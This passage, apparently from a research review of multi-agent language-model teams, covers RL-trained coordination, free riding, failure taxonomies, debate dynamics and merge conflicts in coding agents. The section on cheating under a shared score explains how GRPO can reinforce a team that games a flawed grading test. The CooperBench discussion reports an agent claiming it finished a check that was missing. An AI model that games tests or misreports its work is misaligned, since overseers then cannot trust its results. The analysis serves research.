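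This decline is faster than the formula predicts if transfers stay equally reliable. If the 93% success rate with four agents came from a single agent completing three transfers, q would be about 0.976, which would give 84% with eight agents and 77% with twelve. So as the team grew, transfers must have become less reliable or agents must have made more mistakes in using what they received. A model that has only waited for three messages may also stop waiting too soon when it needs fifteen.

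Training on teams of different sizes might help, but Jha and colleagues did not try it.

### When silence pays

Individual rewards made agents less willing to share. An agent's own message never helps it complete its own list, because it already knows its own number. In a team of four, the outcome depends on how many agents share:

| Agents that send their number | Agents that can complete the list |
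|---|---|
| All four | All four |
| Three | Only the silent one |
| Two or fewer | None |

If three agents share their information, the fourth can answer whether or not it sends a message. If it stays silent, the others lose their reward but it keeps its own. When every agent stays silent for this reason, none of them can answer. Economists study the same conflict in public goods games, in which everyone does better if all contribute, but each player does better by letting the others contribute.

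Training directly reinforced the silence. With individual rewards, the update compares all 32 agents that attempted a problem. If exactly one agent on a team stays silent, only that agent can be right, so it gets a positive advantage and its teammates get negative ones. Late in training, silent agents answered correctly 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages. But having a silent member lowered a team's success by about six points. Almost half of all agents had learned to read their inbox before sending anything, and three quarters of the failures involved an agent that never sent a message.

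The agents' written reasoning shows little sign that they deliberately chose to exploit teammates. Silent agents mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their turns, and in 47% they wrote that they planned to send their number. The prompt, which was the same in every version of the experiment, told them that the team shared a reward. Training can therefore produce this kind of free riding without any reasoning about it, by reinforcing silence when it succeeds.

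A shared reward removes the conflict because each agent gains when any teammate succeeds. On this task, comparing whole teams was enough to teach all four agents to contribute, without assigning credit to individual agents.

In the search task, individual rewards did no harm. Teams trained with them found the exit 91% of the time, compared with 90% for the shared reward. Jha and colleagues explain that teammates' reports help an agent reach the exit itself, so communicating also serves the agent's own interest. This is clearest for a message that claims a branch, since it can keep teammates out of the sender's way. But a report that a branch is empty could help a rival reach the exit first, and only the first agent there earns a reward. The model had learned to send such reports by imitation before reinforcement learning began, and 200 updates may not have been enough for this weaker conflict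 to change the habit.

### Dividing a search

For the search task, Jha and colleagues first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on script-generated demonstrations from a smaller tree. In these, four explorers announced which branch they were taking, reported branches they had finished, and left any branch that a teammate had reported empty. The single agent in the comparison learned from matching demonstrations without messages, then trained on the same problems with the same number of attempts and the same token allowance per agent.

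| Training | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| s³ | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Single agents, best of four | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Team without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |

At the end of training, the team led best-of-four by 9.4 points. About three points of this lead were already present after training on demonstrations. The rest came from reinforcement learning, which helped the team but not the single agents.

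The evidence for this advantage is weaker than for the number task. A t-test on the six repeats puts the chance of a difference this large at about 3% if the two methods were equal. But Jha and colleagues made two comparisons, with and without demonstrations, and correcting for this doubles the figure to 6%, just above the usual 5% limit. All six repeats also used the same 32 trees and the same trained models, so the test does not account for luck in training or in the choice of trees.

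The lead depends on the number of agents:

| Number of agents | Team's lead over best-of-N, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

With six agents, the lead is significant in the corrected test. With eight or more, it disappears because independent agents find the exit nearly every time, which leaves little room for improvement. A harder tree would be needed to show whether communication helps large teams. An agent trained for teamwork does worse alone than one trained to search alone, so the training is a disadvantage if the model must also work without teammates.

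Removing messages lowered success with four agents by 19 points, but this overstates the value of communication. The team without messages started from the same demonstrations as the team with them, so it had learned to search in a way that relied on teammates' reports. It also did about 10 points worse than four independent agents. Its members tended to take the first door on the list and often failed when the exit was behind the third, while agents trained alone spread out over the three doors by chance.

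The messages did not improve the first division of the search either. All four agents announced a branch before reading anything, and 40% of these announcements repeated a teammate's choice, the same rate as if the four had chosen at random among three doors. Messages helped after that. Only 14% of later announcements were duplicates, and overall the agents overlapped in the rooms they visited about half as much as the team without messages.

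Communication also let mistakes spread. Agents sometimes reported a branch as empty after seeing only part of it. When an agent made such a report after visiting half the branch or less, the exit was in that branch 13% of the time. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

The demonstrations were essential. Without them, the trained team found the exit only 13.5% of the time, slightly less often than single agents also trained without them (15.1%). After reinforcement learning, the team still used the script's method of coordination. It kept the two kinds of message almost word for word and mainly became somewhat better at using them.

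### A smaller run for about $50

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and training software, repeated the number task on a smaller scale in November 2026. Its *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) reports a cost of about $50 for five hours on two H200 graphics processors. The company used the same 0.6-billion-parameter model in teams of four and subtracted a penalty for tokens from the team's reward.

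According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news report on the project, success over 75 updates rose from 6.6% in the first five to 82.3% in the last five. Each team's token use fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. The final model solved 26 of 32 held-out problems (81%).

The run also tested repeated attempts by the untrained team. With eight attempts per problem, and success if any one was right, the untrained team scored 37.5% and used about 103,000 tokens. The trained team did more than twice as well with less than a tenth of the tokens, not counting those spent on training. The untrained team's score is close to the 42% expected by chance from eight independent attempts that each succeed 6.6% of the time.

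This makes it less likely that Jha and colleagues' result came from a lucky training run, though the task and the model were the same. Training speed may vary more. When Hugging Face repeated the exercise with TRL, its library for training language models, the model solved 60.9% of the held-out problems after 50 updates.

### Learned or designed organization?

Jha and colleagues argue that designers can only guess how a team should work, while a trained team can adapt to the task. They compare a fixed organization to a centrally planned economy, where no planner could gather everything the workers knew. They also point to reasoning models, which improved most when developers rewarded correct answers and let the models find their own way to reason.

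Their experiments support part of this argument. On the number task, the untrained model almost always failed even though the prompt explained what to do, so written instructions were not enough for a model of this size. Training made the model reliable and also taught the agents to work efficiently by sending one message each, although the prompt contained an example of such a message. On the search task, however, people had designed the coordination method and written it into the demonstrations.

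Neither task requires much organization. In the number task, the agents all end up doing the same thing, and in the search task they only need to go through different doors. A large program or a long report has parts that depend on one another, and a team writing one may need someone to decide what the parts are. The number and search tasks give an agent little reason to take on that job.

The designed approach also fits what current models do well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear order of authority. A main agent that starts subagents uses them as tools.

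A simple design could also solve the number task. If one agent in a team of sixteen collected all the numbers, the others would need to send only 15 messages in total, compared with 240 deliveries when everyone writes to everyone. At q = 0.9, the collector would receive all 15 messages only 21% of the time, but the harness could track missing numbers and request them again. Retrying each failed transfer once would raise q to 0.99 and the chance of the collector receiving every number to 86%. But the whole team would then depend on one agent, and somebody would have to know in advance that the task needs a collector.

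Avalon-M1 combines a built-in leader with a collective reward. Jha and colleagues describe it as a 120-billion-parameter model that runs a small organization. One copy acts as chief executive, hires up to eight specialists, writes their roles and can dismiss them. The agents exchange messages and files, and any agent can read a teammate's full record of work. Training adds up all the agents' rewards and penalizes the chief executive for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allows. Like PARL's bonus for starting subagents, the penalty encourages delegation whether or not the task needs it.

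Avalon-M1 reports a gain over a single agent, but giving the single agent the same number of tokens and more time to think recovers about three fifths of that gain. The comparison does not include a single agent trained on the same tasks, so some of the remaining two fifths could come from training rather than from working as an organization. The paper also does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the model's earlier imitation of recorded examples.

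Jha and colleagues trained a single agent for comparison in the search task, but they did not train a team with a leader in either task. The missing experiment would give the same model, tasks and token allowance to two teams, one with a leader and one without. It would also need tasks where the best way to organize the team is not obvious beforehand, since a designer could write down the protocol that s³ took 200 updates to learn on the number task.

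## How does coordination break down during a task?

A final score shows that a team failed but not how, so researchers study coordination failures by reading transcripts. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 annotated transcripts from seven frameworks, which are ready-made harnesses for running teams. From a close reading of 150 transcripts they developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 types of failure in three groups:

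| Group | Share of all failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step that is already done (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%) |

A system design failure occurred in ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. A user asked for a Wordle game with a new five-letter word each day, and the agents wrote a program that chose from a short fixed list. Cemri and colleagues then repeated the request and ruled out a fixed list, but the agents used one again.

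In one case of misalignment between agents, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. The login kept failing until the task failed.

Verification failed when ChatDev's agents reviewed a chess program. They checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess, and the team delivered the program with bugs.

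### How far the labels go

The shares in the table are approximate. Three annotators who independently labeled 15 transcripts reached an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This is high, but the sample is small, and a language model labeled most of the full collection. Automated labels can be unreliable. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several judge models the same team answers and reference answers, and the judges disagreed about why the teams had failed.

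Many of the failures MAST records in multi-agent systems also have little to do with coordination. An agent working alone can repeat a step or act against its own reasoning. The types that require a second agent are rare, with withholding information accounting for 0.8% of failures and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. Yet MAST has no type for serial collapse or for two agents making conflicting edits to the same file.

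The transcripts came from older models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to three newer models and found that approving a wrong result best separated failed runs from successful ones. This happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some difference is inevitable, since a run that ends with a wrong answer usually contains a step where an agent accepted it.

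The mix of failures also depends on how the team is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversation resets do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Repeated steps were the most common failure in MAST, so the failure proportions it reports may not apply to teams with separate context windows.

### What a partner costs

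Measuring coordination itself requires tasks that one agent can do alone. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and meeting schedules. They split each puzzle into two partial views, neither of them enough to solve it, and gave one view to each of two copies of a model. In a maze, for example, each copy saw about half of the cells. The copies exchanged messages until one ended the conversation with an answer.

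The collaboration tax is the score of one agent with the whole puzzle minus the pair's score. A program scores every answer from 0 to 1, so a route that is correct for half its length earns partial credit. Sun and colleagues tested 11 models from seven providers, with 50 attempts at each task in each condition. On average, a pair lost 28% of the solo score.

One further condition gave both partial views to a single agent, which had to merge them without a partner:

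| Type of task | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both views | Two agents, one view each | Average share of solo score lost by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraints, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

Merging the views is easy for one agent. On spatial tasks, it lowers the score by 0.049 points, while dividing the work between two agents lowers it by another 0.273, or 85% of the total loss. That share is 86% for relational tasks and 80% for constraint tasks. Either agent could have copied its whole view into its first message and let its partner solve the puzzle, which would have been close to the single-agent condition, but the pairs often failed to do this or anything equally effective.

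Stronger models lose less when they work in pairs. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score, while GPT-5 fell about 6%, from 0.994 alone to 0.932 with a second copy. On constraint tasks, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than one copy. However, strong models find these puzzles so easy that the results may hide losses that would appear on harder tasks. The experiment also covers only pairs and program-generated puzzles.

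Sun and colleagues also paired strong models with a weak one. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.869, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352, and one of each scored about 0.73. That is above the midpoint of 0.61, so the stronger partner made up for some of the weaker one's mistakes. The result is tentative because there were only three such combinations, but it matters for systems in which a strong main agent directs cheaper subagents.

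### Four steps that failing pairs skip

Sun and colleagues grouped 700 descriptions of failed conversations into four missing steps:

1. **Grounding:** every claim comes from something that one of the agents can actually see. In a street puzzle, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls with their rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected other coordinates but not the walls, and the two agreed on a route through a map that was partly invented.
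2. **Querying:** an agent asks its partner for a specific missing fact. In a logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing their own clues, never asked for one, and got 1 of 12 entries right.
3. **Integration:** an agent writes out the combined information before proposing an answer. Two copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed on a single move in a maze and then ended the conversation, without ever describing the maze as a whole.
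4. **Re-deriving:** the partner works through the proposed answer again before accepting it. In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro combined the two maps, proposed a route and ended the conversation in one message. The first step of the route went through a cell that its own map marked as a wall, and its partner had no chance to object.

A judge model checked every conversation for these four steps. Two thirds of the failed conversations lacked at least two of them, and 13% had all four. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on the first three steps and less well on the fourth, re-deriving.

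Sun and colleagues tested whether the missing steps cause the failures by adding four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to cite a source for each claim, ask one specific question early on, write out the combined information before proposing an answer, and recompute a partner's answer before the conversation could end. Together, the instructions recovered 38% of the tax, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 52%. They recovered 27% on spatial tasks and 53% on constraint tasks. The estimate for relational tasks was 41%, but its interval ran from 3% to 79%.

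Leaving out one instruction at a time shows which ones mattered:

| Instructions | Share of the tax recovered |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% |
| Without grounding | 28% |
| Without querying | 18% |
| Without integration | 36% |
| Without re-deriving | 10% |

In ordinary conversations, whether a pair wrote out its combined information was the best single predictor of the tax, but removing the instruction to do this made almost no difference. It may have predicted the tax only because pairs that write out the information also tend to check it. Requiring a second calculation had the largest effect.

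Adding a few sentences to the prompt recovered a substantial part of the loss without any training, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The main results show an average rise of 0.079 points, while a separate comparison over 31 tasks shows a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, about half as much. The instructions also made the conversations 43% longer in characters, although the agents took fewer turns.

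### Do agents track what their partners know?

An agent might fail to ask for a fact because it has lost track of who knows what. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's knowledge and beliefs theory of mind. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to build a theory-of-mind test from MAST's misalignment transcripts. They kept a transcript only if one agent had acted without considering what another knew or needed, and if the text supported a question with a clear answer. In one item, a supervisor has supplied account passwords, but the agent that operates Spotify needs an access token. The model being tested has to work out what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervisor should provide.

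Of 242 transcripts, 39 (16%) met the conditions. Some of the others lacked enough evidence for a clear question. In many more, the problem was something else, such as how a tool or the harness worked. Most of what MAST labels as misalignment therefore can't be traced with confidence to a mistake about what a partner knew.

Ishfaq and Melo then used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 39 items, and tested it on 28 others. It passed the same two items before and after training. This result doesn't show whether such training could work, because the learning rate was so low that no weight changed by more than about 0.000007, and the trained model gave the same answers as the original. The test also scored answers by the words they shared with a reference answer, so it could pass a wrong answer or fail a correct one that was worded differently.

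Ishfaq and Melo cite an earlier study in which models correctly answered over 80% of questions about how a cooperative environment worked, but under 40% of those that required them to model a partner's knowledge. In another study they cite, leading models could report what a partner believed but failed all of the hardest tasks that required them to act on it. To train this ability, a developer would therefore need to reward what the agent does with its knowledge of a partner's beliefs.

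### Debates that do not recover

In a debate, every agent has the same question. The agents answer, read one another's answers and revise their own, often for several rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models and compared them with 500 successful ones:

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
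|---|---|---|
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Faulty consensus or decision | 51% | 93% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Faulty reasoning and misuse of evidence were equally common in failed and successful debates, and 91% of the successful ones contained at least one error. Afterwards, however, agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates, compared with 20% of successful ones, and kept a wrong interpretation of the question in 60%, compared with 8%. Many of these problems began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers.

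The difference in recovery exists partly by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its errors. The equal rates of faulty reasoning are more informative because they don't follow from the definition.

Debates also tended to preserve the majority's view. Agents with a correct minority answer failed to change the result in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven reduced reasoning errors but not the overall failure rate, and majorities overruled correct minorities more often. Letting the agents look up evidence helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine several facts.

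### When discussion lowers accuracy

Discussion can correct agents that are wrong and mislead agents that are right. Its net effect depends on how often each happens and on how many agents are right to begin with. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion, a the chance that the round corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it misleads a right one. The expected change in accuracy is

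(1 − p) × a − p × b

This is zero when p equals

p* = a/(a + b)

Above this threshold, discussion lowers accuracy, because there are too few wrong agents left to correct. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves this result and shows that each further round brings accuracy closer to the threshold. The remaining distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b, or 0.6 in the example:

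| Agents right at the start | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% | 78% |

Staying below the threshold becomes harder as models improve. When agents are right 95% of the time and a is still 0.3, discussion helps only if b is below 0.016. An agent with the right answer must then keep it in more than 98% of the rounds in which it hears other views.

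Pitre and colleagues' results show the same effect for whole teams. They recorded whether the majority was right at the start and at the end of each debate, which gives values for a and b if the majority's answer takes the place of a single agent's:

| Questions | Majority right at start | a | b | Threshold | Majority right at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six datasets | 39% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 78% | 56% |
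| MMLU (exam questions) | 54% | 0.29 | 0.03 | 92% | 66% |
| Ethics (moral judgments) | 71% | 0.11 | 0.17 | 39% | 62% |

On the exam questions, discussion corrected a wrong majority far more often than it misled a correct one. On moral judgments, the teams started well above the threshold and lost nine percentage points. Agents can check an exam answer by calculation or against known facts, but they have less to check a moral judgment against, so they may rely more on what the others think.

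The formula assumes that a and b are the same whatever the other agents believe. In a real debate, an agent that disagrees with six others is more likely to give way than one that disagrees with two. Conformity then helps when the majority is right and harms when it is wrong, so the simple threshold no longer holds exactly. The formula also doesn't distinguish between an agent that gives way to a good argument and one that gives way because it is outnumbered. Training could try to separate the two by rewarding agents for changing a wrong answer and for keeping a right one under pressure.

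### Cheating under a shared score

An agent can also raise the team's score by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test that grades the work. This is a particular risk for teams that train on a shared score, because a team has more chances than a single agent to discover a cheat. If the reward is based on the team's best result, one successful cheat is enough to raise the shared score.

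GRPO can then reinforce the cheat strongly. Suppose eight teams attempt a hard problem, seven fail honestly, and one scores 1 by exploiting a flaw in the test. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the cheating team's advantage is about +2.65 and each honest team's is about −0.38. Every agent on the cheating team receives the +2.65, including those that only passed the trick on or didn't report it. The model therefore learns to cheat, to share cheats with teammates, and to accept cheating by them.

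Individual credit would not prevent this cheating. If removing one agent's cheat lowers the team's score from 1 to 0, a difference reward gives that agent full credit, so the team's score must not reward the cheat in the first place. Separate context windows can limit how far a cheat spreads within a team, because subagents cannot copy work they never read. However, the main agent can still pass on a trick from one subagent's report in its instructions to the next.

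### Weak models, poor design or too little training?

A lack of reasoning ability explains little of the collaboration tax, because every model in the experiment could merge the two views much better alone than with a partner. The main evidence for blaming weak models is that the tax fell steadily from the weakest models to the strongest. If this trend continues, better models will coordinate well without special effort.

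Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue that larger models can make coordination failures worse because they defer more readily to a confident first opinion. They had four agents judge credit applications one after another, each reading the earlier opinions. Later agents corrected about 20% of errors when the models were small, but under 0.1% when the models had 70 billion parameters or more.

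This evidence is limited because the models were old, the applications were artificial, and large models might agree nearly all the time even without reading the earlier opinions. A larger model also helped in another version of the experiment, in which four agents voted and a judge decided. The system built on a 3-billion-parameter model approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores, while one built on a 70-billion-parameter model approved 75%.

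Those who blame the team's design can point to changes that helped without a better model. Cemri and colleagues raised ChatDev's success on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 40.6% by reorganizing how its agents worked together. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order of the four agents moved approval rates by at least 14 percentage points, even with a large model. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces specific forecasting mistakes to the way the team was designed. Agents that criticized one another's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view, while in teams that worked in sequence, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence.

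But redesign has so far solved only part of the problem. The reorganized ChatDev still failed on most tasks, and more than 60% of the tax remained with Sun and colleagues' instructions. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, assigning roles or adding a hierarchy did not significantly reduce failures overall.

The strongest evidence that coordination fails for lack of training comes from the number-listing task, where Jha and colleagues used training to raise success from 2% to 93% with the same model, prompt and harness. Training's effect on coordination is less clear elsewhere. Xu and colleagues' team of agents outperformed a single agent by about as much before training as after. The calculating agent in ReMA contributed less after training than before. Wu and colleagues found that larger models with no training in the harness benefited from subagents about as much as their trained model did.

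The three explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Jha and colleagues' small model needed training to follow a routine that its prompt already described, while much larger models can often follow such a description directly. Training may therefore teach small models to do what larger ones can do from a prompt. It could still help large models with judgments that are hard to describe in a prompt, such as when to distrust a teammate's report. There is little public evidence on this because most experiments that isolate the effect of training on coordination have used small models.

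## How is parallel work merged into one result?

Agents working in parallel produce several results, but the team usually needs one. If every agent solved the whole problem, the team has to choose among complete answers and may miss the right one. If each agent investigated a part, the main agent has to write one answer from partial reports and can leave out or misread something important. If the agents all changed the same product, such as a code base, edits that work separately can fail when combined.

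### Choosing among complete answers

The simplest way to choose among the agents' answers is a vote, which fails when agents tend to make the same mistake. Suppose each agent gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. As the team grows, its best-of-N score rises, but so does the chance that the wrong answer wins the vote.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, measured how much this matters. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters solve problems from four mathematics competitions, put its solutions into groups of eight, and merged each group in several ways. These are the averages over the four competitions:

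| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single solution | 33.0% |
| A judge model picks one of eight | 37.1% |
| The small model reads all eight and writes an answer | 41.5% |
| Majority vote | 42.4% |
| The small model does the same after training | 46.5% |
| At least one of the eight is right | 54.7% |

The vote missed the right answer in many groups that contained it. The judge did worse than the vote, even though the judge had about 40 times as many parameters as the model whose work it judged. Writing a new answer has an advantage over both because the model can combine correct steps from solutions that each contain mistakes elsewhere.

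### Writing one answer from several reports

A main agent that merges its subagents' reports depends on what they wrote down. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured what such reports lose, using chains of agents that worked one after another. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, each game simple enough to explain in 300 characters. In one version, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played the game once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters, based on the note it had received and its own attempt.

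All six models learned less in the chain. After eight agents, the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four attempts. Passing on the complete record removed the loss, so changing agents was not the cause. Liu then kept the 300-character limit but let each writer consult the record of all earlier attempts. On the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70 to 82% of what the chain had lost. Most of the loss therefore came from summarizing summaries. An agent may see a lamp blink and leave it out of its note because it seems unimportant. A later agent that finds out what blinking lamps mean then has no record of the earlier observation. Asking the writers to record evidence or to keep a list of open questions made little difference.

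Parallel subagents that report directly to a main agent summarize their work only once, but some research systems have more layers of summary. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents extract information from documents, aggregators condense it into short reports, and a writer builds the final report from those. Liu's results suggest that the writer in such a system should be able to consult the original material, although Liu did not test parallel teams.

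Reports from parallel subagents can also contradict each other. Suppose one subagent reports that a company's revenue was $4.0 billion and another reports $4.4 billion. Both may be right, one for the calendar year and the other for the company's financial year, in which case an average would be wrong for both. A vote among more subagents would not help much if most of them had read the same press release. The main agent needs to find out why the figures differ. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), the main agent can respond to a gap or a disputed claim by sending another agent to do a focused search or verify the claim, while the rest of the team keeps working.

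Checks before merging can show whether each report cites its sources and whether the subagents worked independently. The harness in *ArcticSwarm* (2026) can isolate a subtask by letting its agent post to the team's shared board but not read it. If that agent reaches the same conclusion as the others, it did not copy the conclusion from the board. A check after merging catches mistakes made while combining the reports, such as adding figures from different years. ArcticSwarm's main agent gets the tool for submitting a report only after its answer passes a check. Neither kind of check will recover a finding that a subagent never reported, unless the check leads to a new search.

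### Textual conflicts and conflicts of meaning

Programmers combine edits with version control software, most often Git. It compares two edited versions of a file with the base, the version both started from. Git can combine the edits automatically if they change different parts of the base. If both change the same part, Git reports a textual conflict and leaves it for someone to resolve. As *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out, this comparison establishes only whether the texts can be combined.

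A conflict of meaning occurs when each change works alone and the combination fails. Git cannot detect it if the edits don't overlap. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example from a program that keeps prices in a database. To save time, agent A changes the function `get_price` so that it stores a copy of every price it looks up. A also changes the existing update function to delete the copy whenever a price changes. Meanwhile, agent B adds a function called `bulk_update`, which writes many new prices directly to the database. B is working from the old code and doesn't know about the copies. After the merge, the program does this:

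| Step | Price in database | Stored copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_price` | 100 | 100 | 100, correct |
| `bulk_update` sets the price to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| `get_price` | 80 | 100 | 100, wrong |

Each agent's own tests pass, because A's tests don't use `bulk_update` and B's version has no stored copies. Only a test that uses both functions on the combined code reveals the mistake.

Such failures are easy to construct, but nobody knows how common they are. Xia and colleagues changed functions from the web framework Django while an agent wrote code that relied on the old versions. The combined code failed in 97% of 108 runs, although Git usually detected no conflict. An accurate message about the other change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. But when agents redid 417 pairs of real changes to Django, only one of 834 runs had a conflict of meaning. Django's developers had reviewed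 and accepted the original changes, so they may have already removed such conflicts. Xia and colleagues also found many false conflicts at first, because they had run fewer tests on each change alone than on the combination.

### Two agents in one repository

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, tested whether pairs of agents can build compatible features. Their benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each agent receives one feature to add, and the two features often require changes to the same code. Human programmers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, which proves that the features are compatible. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can send each other messages at any time. The harness then merges their changes, with a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent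 builds both features itself:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across all five models, pairs succeeded 46% less often than single agents. The paper's abstract gives an average of 30%, which does not match the paper's own counts. The features are small, about 52 changed lines each, so one agent can easily keep both in its context.

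Messages reduced textual conflicts but did not make the pairs more successful when all the merging tools were used. With an ordinary Git merge, messages raised GPT-5's success from 13.9% to 20.4%. With all the tools, including the small model, success was 27.9% with or without messages. The agents mostly used messages to agree on who would edit which lines, and the merging tools could often resolve overlapping edits anyway. In one failed run, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

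Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had learned what its partner was doing but carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent said it would add a check at certain lines and later reported it finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not have noticed, since neither agent could see the other's copy of the code. In the remaining 26%, the agents communicated poorly, such as by leaving questions unanswered.

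On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each added agent brings another feature that has to work, but this decline was steeper than independent failures would produce. If each feature worked independently 83% of the time, two would both work 69% of the time, all three would work 57% of the time, and all four 47%.

These models date from 2025, but newer ones have the same difficulty. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built tasks in which two requests either compete for the same code or depend on a shared interface, the names and data formats through which two pieces of code connect. They chose the tasks so that simply combining two separate solutions to competing requests would fail. Claude Opus 4.8 had these success rates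 on 85 tasks:

| Arrangement | Competing requests | Shared interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Main agent with both requests, one subagent for each | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The main agent did nearly as well as the single agent, probably because it knew both requests before it divided the work. Working in turn was almost as good and used about as many tokens as working at once, but it gives up the speed of parallel work.

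Using a model to resolve merge conflicts raised Claude's success rate on competing requests only slightly, from 14% with Git alone to 16%. Even when each parallel agent could run the tests for its own request before the merge, only 38% of the pairs succeeded, compared with 98% for a single agent that had the tests for both. When two changes shared an interface, 53% of the failures involved changes that merged without a textual conflict but were inconsistent in a name, a function's inputs or the format of the data.

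The agents usually discussed the right code, but often too late. They left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. In another version of the experiment, each agent also knew its partner's request. Most pairs with competing requests then decided which agent would own the disputed code. These pairs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others.

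### Cursor builds SQLite

Two software companies have described how they handled merging and ownership in much larger teams. Cursor, which sells AI programming tools, had an older and a newer version of its swarm build the database engine SQLite from scratch. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to its source code, its tests or the internet. Cursor scored the results on millions of database queries with known answers, without telling the agents about this test.

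Planner agents divide the goal into parts and make the design decisions, and worker agents write the code. In the older swarm, two planners sometimes built the same component in different ways because neither knew about the other. In the newer swarm, a planner must divide the work so that no two parts involve making the same decision. Planners that knew about each other could still repeatedly reverse each other's changes. Planners now record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference that the compiler checks. If two documents conflict, a separate agent reconciles them.

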